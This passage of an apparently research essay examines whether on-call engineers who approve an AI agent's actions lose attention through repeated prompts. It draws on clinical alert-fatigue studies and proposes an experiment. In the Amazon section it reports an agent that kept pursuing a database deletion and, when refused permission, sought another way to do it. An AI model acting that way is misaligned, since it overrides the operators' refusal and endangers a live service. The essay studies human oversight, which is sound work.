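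Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and workload. They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering 1.27 million clinical reminders (about vaccines or blood tests, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, but those who saw more patients did not. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

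Repetition therefore seems to matter more than the amount of work. But Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat only if the same clinician saw it again for the same patient in the same year. Such a reminder often contains nothing new, so a clinician who has already made the decision has good reason to dismiss it. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Either reasoned decisions or personal habits would produce this pattern. The equivalent in an incident is an agent that requests the same restart twice, so the figures are weak evidence of how engineers would treat a new command in a familiar confirmation prompt.

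Ancker and colleagues tracked monthly acceptance of six newly introduced reminders to test whether repeated exposure itself made clinicians less responsive to alerts. Only acceptance of the flu vaccination reminder declined after an early peak, probably because many patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of desensitization.

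This test could easily have missed habituation, because a monthly average can hide a steep early fall. The typical clinician also received more than 4,000 reminders a year and had probably habituated to their general format before the new ones arrived. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials that might suit their patients fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

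*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) tracked doctors' responses to a custom alert from the first time they saw it. A hospital in Singapore had introduced the alert for patients who had had a urinary catheter for a long time. It was shown 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91% of the time. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their 60th. Doctors may have sped up partly because they only had to recognize an alert they had already read. Those who reached a 60th alert may also have been faster from the start.

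Wang and colleagues then calculated the strength of each doctor's habit, H, which starts at 0 and is updated after every alert:

new H = H + α × (a − H),

where a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. With α = 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H to 0.65. The higher a doctor's H, the more likely they were to dismiss the next alert, even after the model allowed for lasting differences between doctors. This fits motor habit, but H is only a weighted record of past dismissals. It would rise in the same way for a doctor who had sensibly left the catheter to another team, because the alert returned each time a doctor opened the record until someone dealt with it.

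*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 2.7 million medication alerts shown to 993 doctors in Seoul over 18 months. The alerts appeared under the prescription and did not stop the doctor from working. Doctors overrode 62% of them, and their override rates averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The trend turned upward only after about a year, which is late for habituation. The researchers did not judge which overrides were appropriate, so the increase does not show that doctors made more mistakes.

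Longer trends are even harder to attribute to individual habituation. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study at two large medical centers in which the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The staff, patients and alerts could all have changed over those nine years.

The clinical studies make it plausible that professionals give less attention to repeated alerts, even when a patient's health is at stake. They do not provide a rate of decline that could apply to engineers, because none of them measured how often participants caught alerts known to be important.

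### Testimony from Amazon

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes the interview.

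He is well placed to see the problem, but the reported interview includes no numbers and does not identify the reviewers he had in mind. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for running agents. According to the French technology site Clubic, that platform has since March 2026 included a feature that checks an agent's actions against automated rules.

Brandwine's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. His example is a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but stops after weeks of false ones. This is closer to the crying-wolf effect than to habituation, because it depends on what follows an alarm. If he is right, changing how a prompt looks would do little to make a reviewer more careful after they have learned that careless approval is safe.

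He also described an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database but became fixated on deleting and recreating it. When the system refused permission, the agent looked for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would harm the live service worked better. If an on-call engineer answers only "No", the agent might send several more prompts for the same dangerous result, and the engineer would have to refuse every one.

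In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted code changes. This rule is compatible with Brandwine's view if senior engineers review a few substantial changes, but it would have the problem he describes if they had to approve hundreds of small ones.

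### Conditions that may slow a decline

Expertise should help engineers understand a command, but the evidence that it preserves their attention is mixed. In Singapore, interns and senior specialists took similar times to dismiss the catheter alert. In Seoul, override rates rose less among professors than among trainees and fellows. Bilal and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that experienced operators may detect subtler errors and junior ones may be less able to spot plausible mistakes. Experienced engineers could therefore catch more errors at the start of an incident, but their catch rate could still decline as fast as that of less experienced engineers.

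An engineer can often see the consequences of a decision within minutes. If a restart fails, the error rate stays high, and the engineer has reason to look harder at the next proposal. Some experimental evidence suggests that consequences help, since people made fewer wrong choices when Busse and colleagues put a small bonus at risk. However, most approvals during an incident will have no bad consequences, which teaches the engineer that approval is safe. Some damage, such as a leaked password, may not become apparent until much later.

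The evidence that accountability helps is weaker. People took fewer risks with Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón's audited dialogs, but that experiment was very small and its penalties followed within seconds, whereas a team usually reviews an incident days later. Amazon's logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf, and Brandwine said that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for any outage it causes. Such accountability could encourage careful reading, but it could also encourage approval, because an engineer who refuses a rollback that would have worked is also responsible for the longer outage.

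Some experimental evidence supports giving engineers rest between incidents, since attention partly recovered overnight in both the scanner and app-store studies. Longer gaps may help more. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians were more likely to accept an alert about a painkiller when more time had passed since the last prescription, and more likely to override it with each additional alert. Recovery could explain the effect of time, but clinicians also have a good reason to override an alert when the patient recently took the drug without trouble.

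The team that D'Antonio and Xie studied had about 14 tickets a week and eight engineers, who took turns being on call for a week. If an agent had requested five confirmations per ticket, the on-call engineer would have seen about 70 prompts that week and then none for seven weeks. But many engineers now spend their other weeks approving a coding agent's actions. If its prompts look much like the operations agent's, habituation could generalize from one to the other, and the seven weeks off call would give engineers little rest from the prompts.

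### What a day's rest might be worth

The app-permission model fitted by Vance and colleagues predicts about 54% adherence to the static warning at the 71st warning if it comes within a run, but about 72% if it is the first after a day's rest.

Suppose an engineer who has reached this point handles an incident with 20 prompts, one of which is harmful and equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. In the model, the day's rest helps only with the first prompt, and the engineer's average chance of catching the harmful one is about 49%, compared with about 48% without any rest. If the 20 prompts came one per day, each would follow a rest, and the average would be about 67%.

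A rest before a long incident would therefore make little difference. Any benefit would also come too early, because the first prompt is usually a harmless request to read something and the rollback comes later. Even the gain from spreading the prompts over 20 days is uncertain, because the model's estimate of the effect of rest is imprecise.

These percentages should not be used to predict how engineers will behave. The students had a short list of forbidden permissions to look for. No such list exists for an outage, because a restart that is safe at noon may be disastrous during a backup. A student who refused an app could also choose another without penalty, while an engineer who refuses a remedy may prolong the outage.

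It is even uncertain whether the catch rate falls or rises as an incident goes on. Nothing a student learned from one app helped with the next, but an engineer learns about the fault from each query the agent runs, and may judge the fifteenth proposal better than the first. The later proposals are also more obviously consequential, and a failed restart may make the engineer more alert. These effects could outweigh habituation. Rest may also make bad commands harder to catch, because an engineer who returns after seven weeks may have forgotten details of the service that would have revealed them.

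### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment on habituation has to separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of what the engineer has learned about the fault, because both normally increase during an incident. The agent could carry out the same investigation in every group and propose the same harmful action at the same point. In one group, it would run nearly all its queries without asking and display the results. In the others, the engineer would have to confirm more of the queries first. All the engineers would then have the same information, but some would have answered 3 prompts before the harmful one and others 15 or 40.

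Participants should be practicing on-call engineers, working on a copy of a service that the researchers can break safely. Bilal and colleagues describe ITBench, a set of 94 realistic IT scenarios that could supply some of the faults. The simulation should include graphs that respond to each action, colleagues who ask for updates, and a bonus that shrinks as the outage continues and disappears if the engineer makes it worse. Otherwise, like Anthropic's testers, participants would have little to lose by approving everything.

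Half of each group, chosen at random, would see static prompts, and the other half would see varied ones. Both designs should have the same text and the same time before a click takes effect, so that an animation cannot act as a hidden delay. The main result would be each design's catch rate at the 4th, 16th and 41st positions.

Choosing the harmful requests for an experiment is difficult because reviewers can disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions as risky or safe reached a kappa of only 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An experiment should use requests that a panel of experienced engineers unanimously rejects when given plenty of time. These requests would be easier to judge than many real ones, but refusing them would clearly be correct.

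The experiment would also need some unusual but harmless requests, to show whether engineers refuse more selectively or just more often, and a comparison group of engineers who judge the harmful requests without time pressure or earlier prompts. Anthropic's test did not include such a group.

If the catch rate stayed the same at 3 and 40 prompts, habituation within an incident would be a minor problem. If it fell with static prompts but not with varied ones, habituation to the prompt's appearance would be the likely cause, and varying the design would be worthwhile. If it fell equally with both, tiredness or a belief that the agent is reliable would be more likely causes, and changing the design would not help much.

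To measure recovery, researchers would bring the same engineers back after random gaps of a day, a week or two months. Each engineer might handle eight incidents, six with one harmful request and two with none. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%, the researchers would need about 170 harmful requests at each of the three counts. That comes to 510 requests, or 85 engineers, if an engineer's answers were independent of one another. Testing whether varied prompts prevent the fall would take about four times as many engineers, even if the varied prompts prevented it completely. Recruiting about 340 on-call engineers for eight sessions each would be expensive, though large technology companies employ enough of them and could build the sessions into their emergency drills.

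Companies could also collect evidence from real work. Mitchell and colleagues and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* both recommend planting known-bad requests among the real ones. The system would have to block any planted request that someone approved. Reviewing planted requests during a live outage would also keep customers waiting longer, so it would be safer to start with routine maintenance.
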